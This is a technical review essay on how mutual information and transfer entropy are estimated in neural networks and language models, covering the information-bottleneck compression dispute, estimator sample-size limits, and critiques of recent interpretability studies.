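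Hintze and Adami also added random noise to the weights connecting a group to its target and measured how much the network's performance dropped. The drop did not correlate with transfer entropy for any group size, under either training method, so transfer entropy did not show which connections these networks needed. The two measures can disagree because a node can pass on information that does not affect the network's answer, or that other nodes also carry. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami had already found, in evolved circuits whose wiring they knew, that transfer entropy sometimes misses real links and suggests false ones.

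*Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters* (2017) applied transfer entropy to evolved networks of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses. It calculated transfer entropy at several delays for each pair of neurons and kept the highest value. This allows for the time a pulse takes to arrive, but the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

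### Mapping language models

A language model has no clock of this kind, but a researcher can impose one from outside. In *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025), the model answers questions in repeated steps, and its answers at one step can affect only the next step. The procedure also prevents the model from copying its previous answer to the same question.

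The paper tracks twelve "computational units" measured from the model's activations. It calculates rank correlations between units one step apart, then applies a causal-inference method restricted to one-step links. To check the inferred links, it also intervenes on one unit during the first 25 steps and measures how the others change. Only the answers connect one step to the next, so the links describe how the model's state develops over repeated answers and may not match the connections within a single forward pass.

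In a dissertation completed at the University of Central Florida in late 2025, Barham maps information flow within the forward pass. Barham argues that transformers are too complex for many existing explanation methods, and borrows transfer entropy from neuroscience as an alternative. According to the abstract, the dissertation also answers criticisms of transfer entropy and validates its use for this purpose. The abstract doesn't name a model, an estimator or a numerical result, so it isn't evidence that the maps are accurate.

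Mechanistic Validity, a site last updated in May 2026, proposes a more specific procedure on its A07 page, which is to find candidate circuits (groups of components that carry out a task together) from recorded activations alone. The site organizes existing methods and does not claim to introduce new ones.

1. Record the components' activations on a set of prompts.
2. For each pair, estimate the conditional mutual information between source and target, given all the other components that could influence the target.
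3. Repeat the estimate on many random subsamples of the prompts, and keep only the links that appear in more than a set fraction of them.
4. Compare the resulting graph with a circuit found by intervention, by counting the links that differ.

Conditioning on other components suits attention heads, which have no past of their own. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* makes the general point that transfer entropy assumes every part of a system influences its own future, while causation entropy does not need to.

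The repeated subsampling helps filter out links that appear by chance. In a network with 9,504 possible links between heads, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would find about 475 links even if none existed, and many of these would not reappear in other subsamples. Subsampling does not filter out links caused by confounders, because a link produced by a shared input will appear in nearly every subsample.

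The site's example command also uses only 40 prompts. A head in the last of 12 layers has 132 heads in earlier layers, so testing one of them means conditioning on the other 131. Forty prompts are far too few for that, even if a single number summarizes each head.

The site argues that the procedure saves computation, because a researcher can record all the activations once, whereas testing every pair by intervention takes a very large number of runs. It recommends using the recordings to find promising links and then checking those by intervention. This makes sense if the first step finds most of the real links, but none of the pages describing the procedure's script reports any results.

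The pages also differ on what the script computes. A07 describes the conditional mutual information above. C03 describes an intervention, in which one component is perturbed and the spread of the effect is measured. C07 describes measuring how well natural variation in one component predicts variation in later ones. Mechanistic Validity's *C08 — Observational Causal Sensitivity Estimation* gives two further options. One is the source's variance multiplied by the square of the gradient, which is the rate at which the target changes as the source changes. The other is the share of the target's variance that a regression on the source explains.

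These calculations can give very different results. Suppose head A and a second head always output the same value, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A later head, B, copies A's output and does not use the second head's output.

| What the script computes | Score for head A | Score for the head that B ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional mutual information with B, given the other head | 0 bits | 0 bits |
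| Change in B when a researcher raises the head's output by 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of B's variance that the head's natural variation predicts | 100% | 100% |
| Squared gradient times variance | 1 | 0 |

Only the perturbation and the gradient distinguish the head that affects B from the one that does not. The gradient is computed from the network's own equations and gives B's response to a small forced change, so it is not purely observational, despite the name of the C08 page.

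### Two meanings of "Granger" in explainable AI

Mechanistic Validity cites CXPlain, a method from 2019, as an example of "Granger-style" importance. To explain a trained model's outputs, CXPlain removes one input at a time, for instance by setting part of a picture to zero, and scores each input by how much the model's error rises. It then trains a second model to predict these scores for new cases.

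CXPlain borrows Granger's idea that a cause improves a prediction, but it tests this by intervention, changing an input and rerunning the same trained model. Granger's test is observational. It uses recorded data and fits a new predictor without the source.

A Granger-style comparison and a removal test can give different results for the same input. Suppose a bank's model receives each applicant's income twice, as a monthly and an annual figure, and uses only the annual one. In a Granger-style comparison, neither figure appears to matter, because a predictor refitted without one can use the other. Removing the annual figure from the trained model raises its error, while removing the monthly figure has no effect. Both results are correct, because the removal test shows which figure the model uses and the Granger-style comparison shows that each figure is redundant in the data.

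Removing an input also creates a problem, because another value has to replace it. If the bank's model treats a zero as an income of zero, the error may rise because the applicant now appears destitute rather than because the information is missing. The score therefore depends on the replacement value as well as the model.

Researchers have also used the name "transfer entropy" more loosely, as Lin and colleagues did for a score they obtained by bypassing attention layers. The score was only partly correlated with the accuracy that remained after masking the same layers. Combinations of layers that left the classifier equally accurate when masked could have very different scores.

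## Why do deterministic layers and binning distort mutual information?

Moldovan and colleagues meant their transfer entropy plots to replace an older chart called the information plane, which has one point for each layer at each stage of training. The horizontal axis shows I(X;T), the mutual information between the network's input X and the layer's activations T, and the vertical axis shows I(T;Y), the mutual information between T and the correct label Y. Researchers have argued since 2017 about why the points move as a network learns. Much of the movement came from how researchers rounded the activations.

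### The information plane dispute

The charts grew out of information bottleneck theory, in which a good representation keeps the information in the input that helps predict the label and discards the rest. Formally, such a representation minimizes I(X;T) − β I(T;Y), where β sets the weight given to information about the label.

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained 50 small networks to sort 4,096 equally likely strings of 12 binary digits into two classes. Each network started from different random weights and had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. The hidden neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function whose output lies between −1 and 1. To calculate mutual information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into.

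In the first few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label. Over the next several thousand, they lost information about the input, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called compression. They attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which calculates each weight update from a small random batch of examples. They also believed compression was largely why the network did not overfit, or learn quirks of its training data that do not carry over to new data.

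In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced this result with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU has no upper limit, so they used 100 equal bins between the smallest and largest activations during training. In the ReLU layers, information about the input only rose.

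They found the same contrast on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, using larger networks and an estimator that adds a small amount of Gaussian noise to each activation instead of binning it.

Compression also did not track generalization, meaning performance on new data. A tanh network trained on only 30% of the patterns overfitted but still compressed. Linear networks, which use neither tanh nor ReLU, did not compress whether they generalized well or badly. Randomness in training was not the cause of compression, because tanh networks compressed about as much when each update used the full training set.

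Saxe and colleagues found support for part of the original intuition. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that did not. The network's information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, although its total information about the input did not fall. The fall happened while the network was fitting the relevant inputs, rather than in a separate later phase.

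The argument began before the paper's first version appeared in 2018. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded during the public peer review that Saxe's team did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and presented a ReLU network that did compress. Saxe's team tried two more estimators and still found no compression in ReLU layers.

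### The true value

A more accurate estimate could not have settled the matter, because the true mutual information in the tanh networks does not change during training. In a deterministic network, each input produces exactly one set of activations in a layer, so no uncertainty about T remains once X is known, and I(X;T) equals the entropy H(T). Suppose there are n equally likely inputs, and no two of them produce exactly the same activations. T then has n equally likely values, and

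I(X;T) = H(T) = log₂ n

For 4,096 inputs, this is 12 bits at every layer and every training step. Even a single neuron can carry all 12 bits, because it only has to output a different number for each input. The information about the label is constant too. If the activations identify the input, I(T;Y) equals I(X;Y) even before training. In this task, that was about 0.99 bits.

The condition that no two inputs produce the same layer output is easy to meet. Tanh never gives the same output for two different numbers, and random weights almost never map two different inputs to exactly the same values. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg et al., 2019) therefore describes compression of the true I(X;T) in such networks as theoretically impossible. ReLU is a partial exception, because a layer loses the difference between several inputs if all its neurons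 output zero for them.

For continuous inputs, the true mutual information I(X;T) between the input X and a layer's output T is usually infinite. If a neuron's output is spread evenly over its range, 30 bins give 4.9 bits of information and a million bins give 19.9, and the estimate keeps growing as the bins shrink. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) cites a proof that I(X;T) is infinite for continuous inputs and many common activation functions, including tanh.

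Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby knew that deterministic functions cause problems for mutual information. In a section on the "crucial role of noise", they suggest treating a neuron's output as a probability. But they used the 30 bins for the hidden layers in their charts.

### How bins turn a constant into a curve

With m bins per neuron, a layer of d neurons has mᵈ possible cells, so its binned information cannot exceed d log₂ m bits. With 30 bins, a layer of two neurons has 900 cells, which limits the estimate to 9.8 bits even though the true value is 12. A layer of ten neurons has about 590 trillion cells for the same 4,096 inputs, so nearly every input can have its own cell. This helps explain why the widest layer in the original experiments stayed close to the 12-bit maximum.

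Changing the bins can also change the conclusion. Consider a single neuron that outputs tanh(wx), with four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so suppose w rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 2. The inputs 1 and 3 give outputs of 0.10 and 0.29 when w is 0.1, 0.46 and 0.91 when w is 0.5, and 0.964 and 0.99999 when w is 2. The negative inputs give the same values with a minus sign. The four outputs always differ, so the true mutual information between input and output is 2 bits throughout.

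| Bins | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 2 | What training appears to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 equal bins from −1 to 1 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit | Add information, then compress |
| 10 equal bins from −1 to 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit | Compress |
| 100 equal bins from −1 to 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | Nothing |
| Bins of width 1 on wx, before tanh | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits | Add information |

The apparent compression comes from saturation, the flattening of tanh at both ends of its range. As the weight grows, the outputs move towards −1 and 1 until they fall in the outermost bins. With very large weights and normally distributed inputs, almost every output lands in one of two bins, so the binned information falls to about 1 bit. ReLU is flat only on the negative side. It maps half of the inputs to zero, so their outputs share one bin. The outputs for the other half spread over more bins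 as the weight grows, so the binned information keeps rising.

The last row of the table follows a test by Saxe and colleagues on the original tanh network. When they spaced the bins evenly on each neuron's input instead of its output, compression disappeared from most layers. When they made the bins as fine as the computer's number format, most layers stayed at 12 bits, and only the smallest ones lost information, near the end of training.

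A network can still use differences that the bins erase. In the example with ten bins, the inputs 1 and 3 share a bin once w reaches 2, where their activations are 0.964 and 0.99999. If a neuron in the next layer multiplies the activation by 1,000 and subtracts 982, it gets about −18 for the first input and +18 for the second, which tanh turns into outputs of about −1 and +1.

This is also why binned values can violate the data processing inequality, under which a layer cannot have more information about the input or the label than the layer it is computed from. When Lorenzen and colleagues used 30 bins on a ReLU network, the binned information about the label increased between some layers, which violates the inequality.

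### Noise in the measurement and noise in the network

Adding noise makes the mutual information finite without bins, but if the noise exists only in the calculation, its size is as arbitrary as the width of a bin. Suppose a linear neuron multiplies an input of variance 1 by w, and the analyst adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the result. For a Gaussian input, the information is

I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + w²/σ²)

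With w and σ both equal to 1, the mutual information is 0.5 bits. Raising w to 10 and dividing the next layer's weight by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, but raises the mutual information to 3.3 bits. Saxe and colleagues use a family of networks like this to show that two networks that compute the same function, and so generalize identically, can have very different mutual information.

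Goldfeld and colleagues instead made the noise part of the network. They added Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron, both in training and in use, so later layers received the noisy values. I(X;T) is then finite and depends on the weights, and the data processing inequality holds. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 did little harm, raising the average number of validation errors from 50 without noise to 51, but a standard deviation of 0.5 raised it to about 2,200.

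They then repeated the original 4,096-pattern experiment with noise of standard deviation 0.005, and the tanh network did compress. Plots of its activations show that this happened because patterns from the same class clustered so tightly that the noise made them hard to tell apart. In a layer of three neurons, information rose until about epoch 28 and began to fall around epoch 80, when the clusters started to form.

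To check this explanation, the team retrained the network with a penalty that kept the neurons from saturating. Clusters did not form and compression almost vanished, yet test accuracy was slightly higher, at 98% compared with 97%. However, a linear version of the network also formed clusters and compressed. This shows that clustering does not require saturation, which limits Saxe and colleagues' explanation.

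Adding noise inside the network is a sounder remedy than adding it only in the calculation, but researchers still have to choose the amount. With more noise, members of the same class are hard to tell apart from the start, so tightening their cluster removes little information. In the tanh network, compression was very mild at the higher noise level, even though clusters still formed. Each noise level also defines a different network, so the result applies to a deterministic network only if the two learn similar representations. Goldfeld and colleagues found that the representations were similar when the noise was small.

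In the noisy networks, the binned entropy rose and fell with the true mutual information, although the values differed. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the binned entropy in the older charts measures how tightly a layer clusters its inputs, at a resolution set by the bins. For example, ten equally full cells would give a value of 3.3 bits.

Clustering is a real property of a layer and useful to know about, but binned entropy is a limited measure of it. The entropy falls if all the activations shrink towards zero, even if their relative positions stay the same. It also doesn't show whether the members of a cluster belong to the same class.

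Binning can miss clustering altogether in wide layers. Goldfeld and colleagues tested an MNIST network with a layer of 128 neurons. Even with two bins per neuron, that layer has more than 10³⁸ cells. The binned entropy stayed at about 13.3 bits, the maximum for 10,000 images, in every layer throughout training. Yet the distances between activations showed that images of the same digit were moving closer together.

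### Bins that follow the activations

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) argued in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* that Saxe's bins were poorly suited to ReLU networks. The largest activation in a ReLU network can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs. If one set of equal-width bins covers the whole range, all the activations of some layers fall into the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues drew new bins for each layer at each epoch, placing the edges so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values.

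They trained 50 networks for each activation function on the 4,096-pattern task. Some of the ReLU networks compressed, some only gained information, and in others the hidden layers hardly changed. The average over all 50 was nearly flat, which hid these differences. Networks with several other activation functions that do not saturate at both ends compressed even on average. Penalizing large weights made ReLU networks compress strongly. Compression correlated significantly with accuracy in the output layer but not in the hidden layers.

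Adaptive bins solve the problem of scale, because doubling every activation in a layer leaves the estimate unchanged. But they can hide real clustering. If a layer had one neuron and all its activations were different, m equally full bins would give log₂ m bits at every epoch, however tightly the activations clustered. In wider layers, the estimate depends on how the neurons' values combine, so it can change between epochs, but it still describes the activations relative to bins that the network does not use.

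By 2020, the evidence was mixed. Of the 20 entries in Geiger's survey, six report compression, five report none, and nine report both or an unclear picture. Geiger concluded that the compression in these charts was often geometric, meaning that activations had shrunk or clustered. Geiger also found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalization more convincing than the evidence for one.

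### Networks with few possible activations

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the choice of bins by training networks whose activations were already discrete. 8-bit quantization rounded every activation to one of 256 values before the next layer received it. This rounding is part of the network's computation, so the network actually loses any information that rounding removes. On the 4,096-pattern task, they could calculate the mutual information exactly by counting every possible input.

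In 50 runs of each network, the output layer compressed with both tanh and ReLU. Among the hidden layers, only the last tanh layer compressed clearly, and the ReLU layers showed little or no compression. This supports Saxe and colleagues on ReLU, but it shows that binning does not fully explain the original finding. With 4-bit quantization, which allows only 16 values, the charts looked more like those made with bins, but the networks fitted the data less well. This suggests that coarse bins discard detail that a network needs.

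On MNIST, the team found slight compression in ReLU layers when the network included a layer of only two neurons, which limited accuracy to about 90%. Wider networks were more than 95% accurate, but the exact calculation showed that mutual information in their hidden layers stayed at its maximum throughout training.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) point out in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* that, even for discrete activations, an entropy estimate obtained by counting N samples cannot exceed log₂ N. For example, twenty independent fair bits have an entropy of 20 bits, but 1,000 samples cannot give an estimate above 10 bits. A layer of eight neurons with 8-bit activations has about 10¹⁹ possible states, and they calculate that a reliable estimate could need 10³⁵ samples.

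They direct this criticism at Lorenzen and colleagues. It applies to MNIST if the images are a sample from all possible handwritten digits. It is much weaker for the 4,096-pattern task, where Lorenzen and colleagues counted every possible input.

Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks on four datasets. The hidden neurons they measured output only 0 or 1, and nearly all the layers were narrow enough for reliable estimates, which with 10,000 test images means about ten neurons at most. In a large majority of the experiments, a layer ended training with at least 25% less information about the input than at its peak. In one MNIST network with 96.8% accuracy, the last hidden layer ended with only slightly more than 3.3 bits of information about the input, so its outputs had mostly collapsed to ten patterns, one for each digit.

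This is good evidence that layers can lose information about the input, but not that training has two phases. In the examples that Nothnagel and Geiger plot, information peaked at the first epoch, with no initial rise. They suggest that small random weights already produce varied patterns of zeros and ones in a binary network. In an ordinary network, small weights produce small activations that fill only a few bins, so binning may also have caused part of the initial rise in the 2017 charts.

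Nothnagel and Geiger found no consistent link between compression and generalization. They compared networks trained with different penalties on large weights, and calculated the rank correlation between a layer's final information about the input, I(X;T), and the network's accuracy. Of the 19 correlations they report, four were significantly negative, meaning that more compressed layers went with higher accuracy, and twelve were significantly positive, meaning that they went with lower accuracy. The values ranged from −0.76 to 0.86. I(X;T) falls whether a layer discards irrelevant detail or information the task requires. The penalty also affects both compression and accuracy, so a correlation in either direction doesn't establish that one causes the other.

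Other recent work treats the measurement problem as established. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) explains that getting finite values on an information plane generally requires a step such as binning or adding noise. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the conflicting findings about compression to estimators that are highly sensitive to their settings.

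Width remains the main obstacle to applying these methods to larger models. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one estimator designed for image networks did not scale to the widths of the standard image classifier families VGG and ResNet. Nothnagel and Geiger expect better estimators to extend their method to slightly wider layers, but not to contemporary networks with the usual datasets. A language model's residual stream is far wider than the layers they expect to reach, so studies of language models have to use other estimators, which require their own assumptions.

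## What do mutual-information studies of language models report, and can the estimates be trusted?

Since 2025, researchers who estimate mutual information in language models have reported that it builds up as a model reads a sentence, peaks before the last layer, and spikes when a model writes words such as "Wait". Several of the published values cannot be mutual information, but some of these studies also include evidence that doesn't depend on the estimates.

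### Information passed between layers

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, proposed a measure called information emergence, meant to show how much meaning a model extracts from a whole sequence beyond what its separate tokens provide. For each layer, they estimated the mutual information between the activation entering the layer and the activation leaving it, at the last token of a sequence. They repeated the estimate with each token fed to the model alone, and subtracted the single-token average from the whole-sequence value. They tested four models, including GPT-2 XL and OpenLlama, with at least 300,000 short sequences per dataset.

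Their estimator is a trained neural bound, based on a method called MINE. A second network, f, gives a score to each pair of activations. Some pairs are real, meaning that both activations come from the same text, and others are shuffled. The estimate is

average of f over real pairs − ln(average of e^f over shuffled pairs)

With unlimited data, this value is at most the true mutual information for any f, and equals it for the best possible f. Researchers therefore train f to maximize the value.

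One dataset is simple enough to check by counting. It contains every list of four different countries from a set of 25, with a comma after each country, such as "France, Mexico, Egypt, Russia,". Because the model is deterministic, the mutual information between two layers cannot exceed the entropy of the text so far.

| Text so far | Possible texts | Maximum (bits) | Estimate for GPT-2 XL | Estimate for OpenLlama |
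|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country | 25 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Two countries | 600 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Three countries | 13,800 | 13.8 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Four countries | 303,600 | 18.2 | 28.4 | 52.3 |
| Four countries and the last comma | 303,600 | 18.2 | 29.5 | 85.6 |

The paper labels these estimates "information emergence", but information emergence would be zero for a single token, so the estimates are presumably the values before subtraction. The estimator works well when there is little information to measure but greatly overestimates larger amounts.

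The counts also explain one of the paper's main findings, that the measure rises only when a new example appears in the list. The comma is always the same, so it can't add information. Chen and colleagues also report higher values for larger models, but the maximum possible value is the same for every model, and the models differ mostly where the estimates exceed it.

The values were much higher for text written by AI than for text written by people. For example, when GPT-2 XL processed the text, the value was 39 for GPT-4 and 19 for humans. The proposed explanation is that language models choose probable tokens, which reduces entropy more. But predictable text starts with less entropy, which lowers the maximum possible value, so this explanation would predict lower values for AI text.

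The estimate can overshoot because the guarantee assumes unlimited data. With a fixed set of pairs, f can memorize which ones are real and give them very high scores. The algorithm printed in the paper makes this easy, because it shuffles the pairs once, trains and evaluates f on the same pairs, and keeps the highest value from up to 10,000 rounds. Evaluating f on new pairs would reveal memorization.

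### The limit set by sample size

Better training would not remove the underlying problem. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that produces a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever distribution the data come from. They proved that, with at least 96% probability, the bound it produces is no larger than

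2 ln N + 5 nats

For 10,000 samples, this limit is 23.4 nats, or 33.8 bits. The type of bound that MINE uses has a stricter limit of ln N, which is 9.2 nats, or 13.3 bits, for the same number of samples.

The general limit exists because a sample gives little information about how many values it has missed. Suppose a researcher records 10,000 activations and no two are the same. The number of possible activations might be infinite, or it might be only ten billion, all equally likely, since 10,000 draws from ten billion values would include a repeat only about once in 200 attempts. In the second case the entropy is 23 nats, and mutual information can't be higher than that, so a method that has to be right in both cases can't guarantee that the mutual information is above 23 nats.

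The stricter limit comes from the average of e^f over shuffled pairs. A pair that turns up on average once in 10,000 draws has more than a one-in-four chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000. If its score f is very high, that pair could dominate the true average, so a cautious bound has to allow for it.

These limits are far below the amount of information activations can hold. If each of the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream carried just 0.1 bits of separate information about the next layer, the total would be 410 bits. Guaranteeing a lower bound of 410 bits would take more than 10⁶⁰ samples under the general limit and about 10¹²³ under the stricter one. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) likewise concludes that the sample size must grow exponentially with the mutual information.

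A researcher can avoid the theorem's limit by assuming something about the distribution, for example that it is Gaussian, or by accepting an estimate without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos suggest training models to estimate two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. On synthetic data, this did better than the existing bounds, but the result can be too high or too low. They also found an error in a published proof that MINE needs only a feasible number of samples.

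The limit also matters much less when one variable has few possible values. Information about a yes-or-no answer can't exceed 1 bit, so mutual information is easier to estimate between activations and a small set of answers than between two layers.

Some estimators err in the opposite direction. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) points out that a trained estimator called CPC cannot give a value above the logarithm of its batch size, the number of samples it compares at once. With a batch of 512, its estimate cannot exceed about 6.2 nats, even if the true value is 100.

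### Estimates based on distance and similarity

Nearest-neighbour estimators, the type Pomarico and colleagues used on their tensor network, estimate the density of data from the distance between each point and its closest neighbours. Xu and colleagues note that such estimators do not scale to high dimensions. One reason is that the distances between points become nearly equal. Two random points from a standard Gaussian distribution in 4,096 dimensions are about 90.5 units apart, with a standard deviation of about 1, so a point's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than the rest. The problem is milder for real activations because they are less evenly spread.

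Kernel methods convert distances into similarities. The usual Gaussian kernel gives two vectors a similarity of exp(−distance²/2σ²), which is 1 if the vectors are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The similarity falls more slowly when the bandwidth, σ, is larger.

*The Generalization Ridge* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025) uses a matrix-based version of this idea, called InfoRidge, to track information about the correct next token through each of four models. The calculation has four steps.

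1. Scale each example's activation to length 1, and calculate the similarity between every pair of examples.
2. Arrange the similarities in a matrix, scale it so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, and calculate their entropy as if they were probabilities.
3. Do the same for the vectors that represent the correct tokens, and for the matrix obtained by multiplying the first two entry by entry.
4. Add the first two entropies and subtract the third.

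The result rose through the early layers, peaked in the upper-middle layers and then fell. In GPT-2 small, trained to continue arithmetic sequences, it peaked at 0.27 in layer 10 of 12 and dropped to 0.02 in layer 12. Chang and colleagues call the peak a generalization ridge and argue that the layers after it increasingly memorize patterns from training.

The drop cannot be a loss of Shannon information. In the version of the task used for training, the answer is one of 13 equally likely numbers, and the model answers correctly 93% of the time. That accuracy requires at least 3.1 bits of information about the answer. The model computes its output from layer 12, so layer 12 must contain at least that much.

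A case with two examples shows how the matrix-based value can be so low. Suppose the two correct tokens differ and the tokens' vectors are at right angles. The activations also differ, so they identify the correct token and carry 1 bit of information about it.

| Angle between the two activations | True information (bits) | Matrix-based value (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 0.81 |
| 8° | 1 | 0.04 |

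The estimate depends on how far apart the activations are, even when they are perfectly distinguishable. The drop at GPT-2's last layer may therefore mean only that activations there point in similar directions. Chang and colleagues found the same trend with two other kernels, but those also measure similarity.

Their accuracy figures are better evidence for specialization in the last layers. They measured accuracy at earlier layers by applying the model's output step directly to them. Between layers 10 and 12, accuracy rose from 53% to 93% on the training version of the task but fell from 57% to 50% on sequences built with other number ranges.

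### Peaks at "thinking tokens"

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, looked for points in this working where the last layer's activation becomes especially informative about the correct answer. In place of mutual information they used the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures whether cases that are similar in one variable are also similar in another:

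HSIC = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

K and L are the matrices of similarities for the two variables, n is the number of cases, H is a matrix that subtracts averages, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a Gaussian kernel, the true HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent, but it is not measured in bits.

On 100 mathematics problems, between 0.5% and 4.8% of the steps were peaks, depending on the model. The words at these peaks were often "So", "Hmm" or "Wait", which the team called thinking tokens. Preventing the models from writing these words reduced their accuracy on mathematics tests, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen other words had little effect.

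The scores are doubtful for two reasons. First, average values ranged from 0.06 for one reasoning model to 4.04 for another, but Gaussian similarities lie between 0 and 1, and HSIC calculated from them with this formula can't exceed 1. The calculation must therefore have differed from the formula. Second, the team plotted a separate curve for each problem, with one activation and one answer vector at each step, and a single pair can't show whether two variables depend on each other. If the calculation treated the coordinates of the vectors as separate cases, the score compares the patterns within two vectors and does not measure information about the answer.

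The blocking experiment shows that the words matter, but not that the peaks explain why. A model that can't write "Wait" may be less able to start correcting itself. A more informative comparison would block equally common linking words that don't appear at peaks.

Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, tested how much the peaks depend on the bandwidth. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of logic problems with at least one peak was 41.5% at a bandwidth of 10, zero at 50 and 60.5% at 200. On mathematics and code, the peaks fell mostly on punctuation and spaces when the bandwidth was narrow, and on words such as "So" and "Let" when it was wide. Whether information appears to peak at thinking tokens therefore depends partly on the bandwidth chosen.

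Yauw and colleagues also had each model solve the same mathematics problems three times. Depending on the model, only 9% to 28% of the peak positions were common to all three solutions. This is weaker evidence of instability than it seems, because the same position can hold different words in differently worded solutions.

They report that problems a model solved reliably had fewer peaks than problems it solved by luck. However, they counted a problem as reliably solved only if its peaks also overlapped between solutions, so the peaks helped define the groups they were comparing. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) used the same kind of score to compare two versions of Qwen3-8B on just one competition problem. It reports that only the version that recovered from its mistake kept gaining information.

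### Compression during training

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, used a softer form of binning to draw an information plane for language models. They scaled each activation to length 1, compared it with a set of random directions, and converted the similarities into weights that add up to 1. Averaging the weights over many activations gives a distribution whose entropy is easy to calculate. To find the information about a token, they subtracted from this entropy the average entropy for activations that share the same token.

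In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, information about the following text rose early in training, and information about the input then fell, as information bottleneck theory predicts. The 1-billion-parameter version did not compress in this way. Across 47 open models, the ratio of output information to input information correlated at 0.52 with performance on six benchmarks, and information about which of two responses people preferred correlated at 0.76.

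As in the earlier information planes, the true value may stay constant throughout training, while the estimate reflects how closely activations cluster, in this case by token. Conklin and colleagues say their estimates describe a particular sample of text and are not the true entropy. Comparisons between models can still be useful because they used the same text and method for every model, and the correlations suggest that this kind of clustering is related to performance. But models from one family share data and design, so the 47 models are not independent tests.

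In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) avoided the estimation problem by measuring entropy instead of mutual information. They applied a model's output step to the residual stream after each layer to get a probability for every possible next token, then calculated the entropy of those probabilities exactly. The resulting entropy profiles of 12 models clustered by family rather than by size. Low entropy means that the probability is concentrated on a few tokens, but those tokens may be wrong.

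### Usable information

Shannon's measure assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an intercepted message in code. It contains as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could break the code, but it is useless to a reader who can't. Their alternative, usable information, counts only what a chosen family of predictors, V, can extract:

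I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve when given X, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct value. H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without X. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X) is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the difference can depend on which variable is being predicted, because Y may be easy to predict from X while X is hard to predict from Y.

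The XOR gate shows how usable information can rise from one layer to the next. Suppose V contains only predictors that use a weighted sum of their inputs. If A and B are independent fair bits, no weighted sum of them predicts A XOR B better than chance, so the usable information is zero. If the next layer keeps A and B and adds a neuron that computes A AND B, the weighted sum A + B − 2(A AND B) equals A XOR B, and the usable information becomes 1 bit. The Shannon information is 1 bit in both layers. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the rise in usable information doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the new feature only makes existing information easier to use.

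In a transformer, that inequality applies to a whole layer, with all token positions taken together. Even Shannon information can rise at a single position, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens.

Usable information is also easier to estimate, because researchers can train a predictor and measure its loss on new data. Xu and colleagues proved that the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, if the predictor family V is simple enough. For linear predictors, their guarantee depends on the magnitudes of the vectors and weights but not directly on the number of dimensions. However, the value depends on the choice of V, so results from studies that use different predictor families aren't directly comparable.

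Across all the test sequences in the InfoRidge experiment, GPT-2 small's own output step was correct 0% of the time when applied to layer 6, 55% at layer 10 and 72% at layer 12. Accuracy is not measured in bits, but these figures suggest that the information available to the output step kept rising while the matrix-based value fell sharply.

### Information that a probe can read but the model does not use

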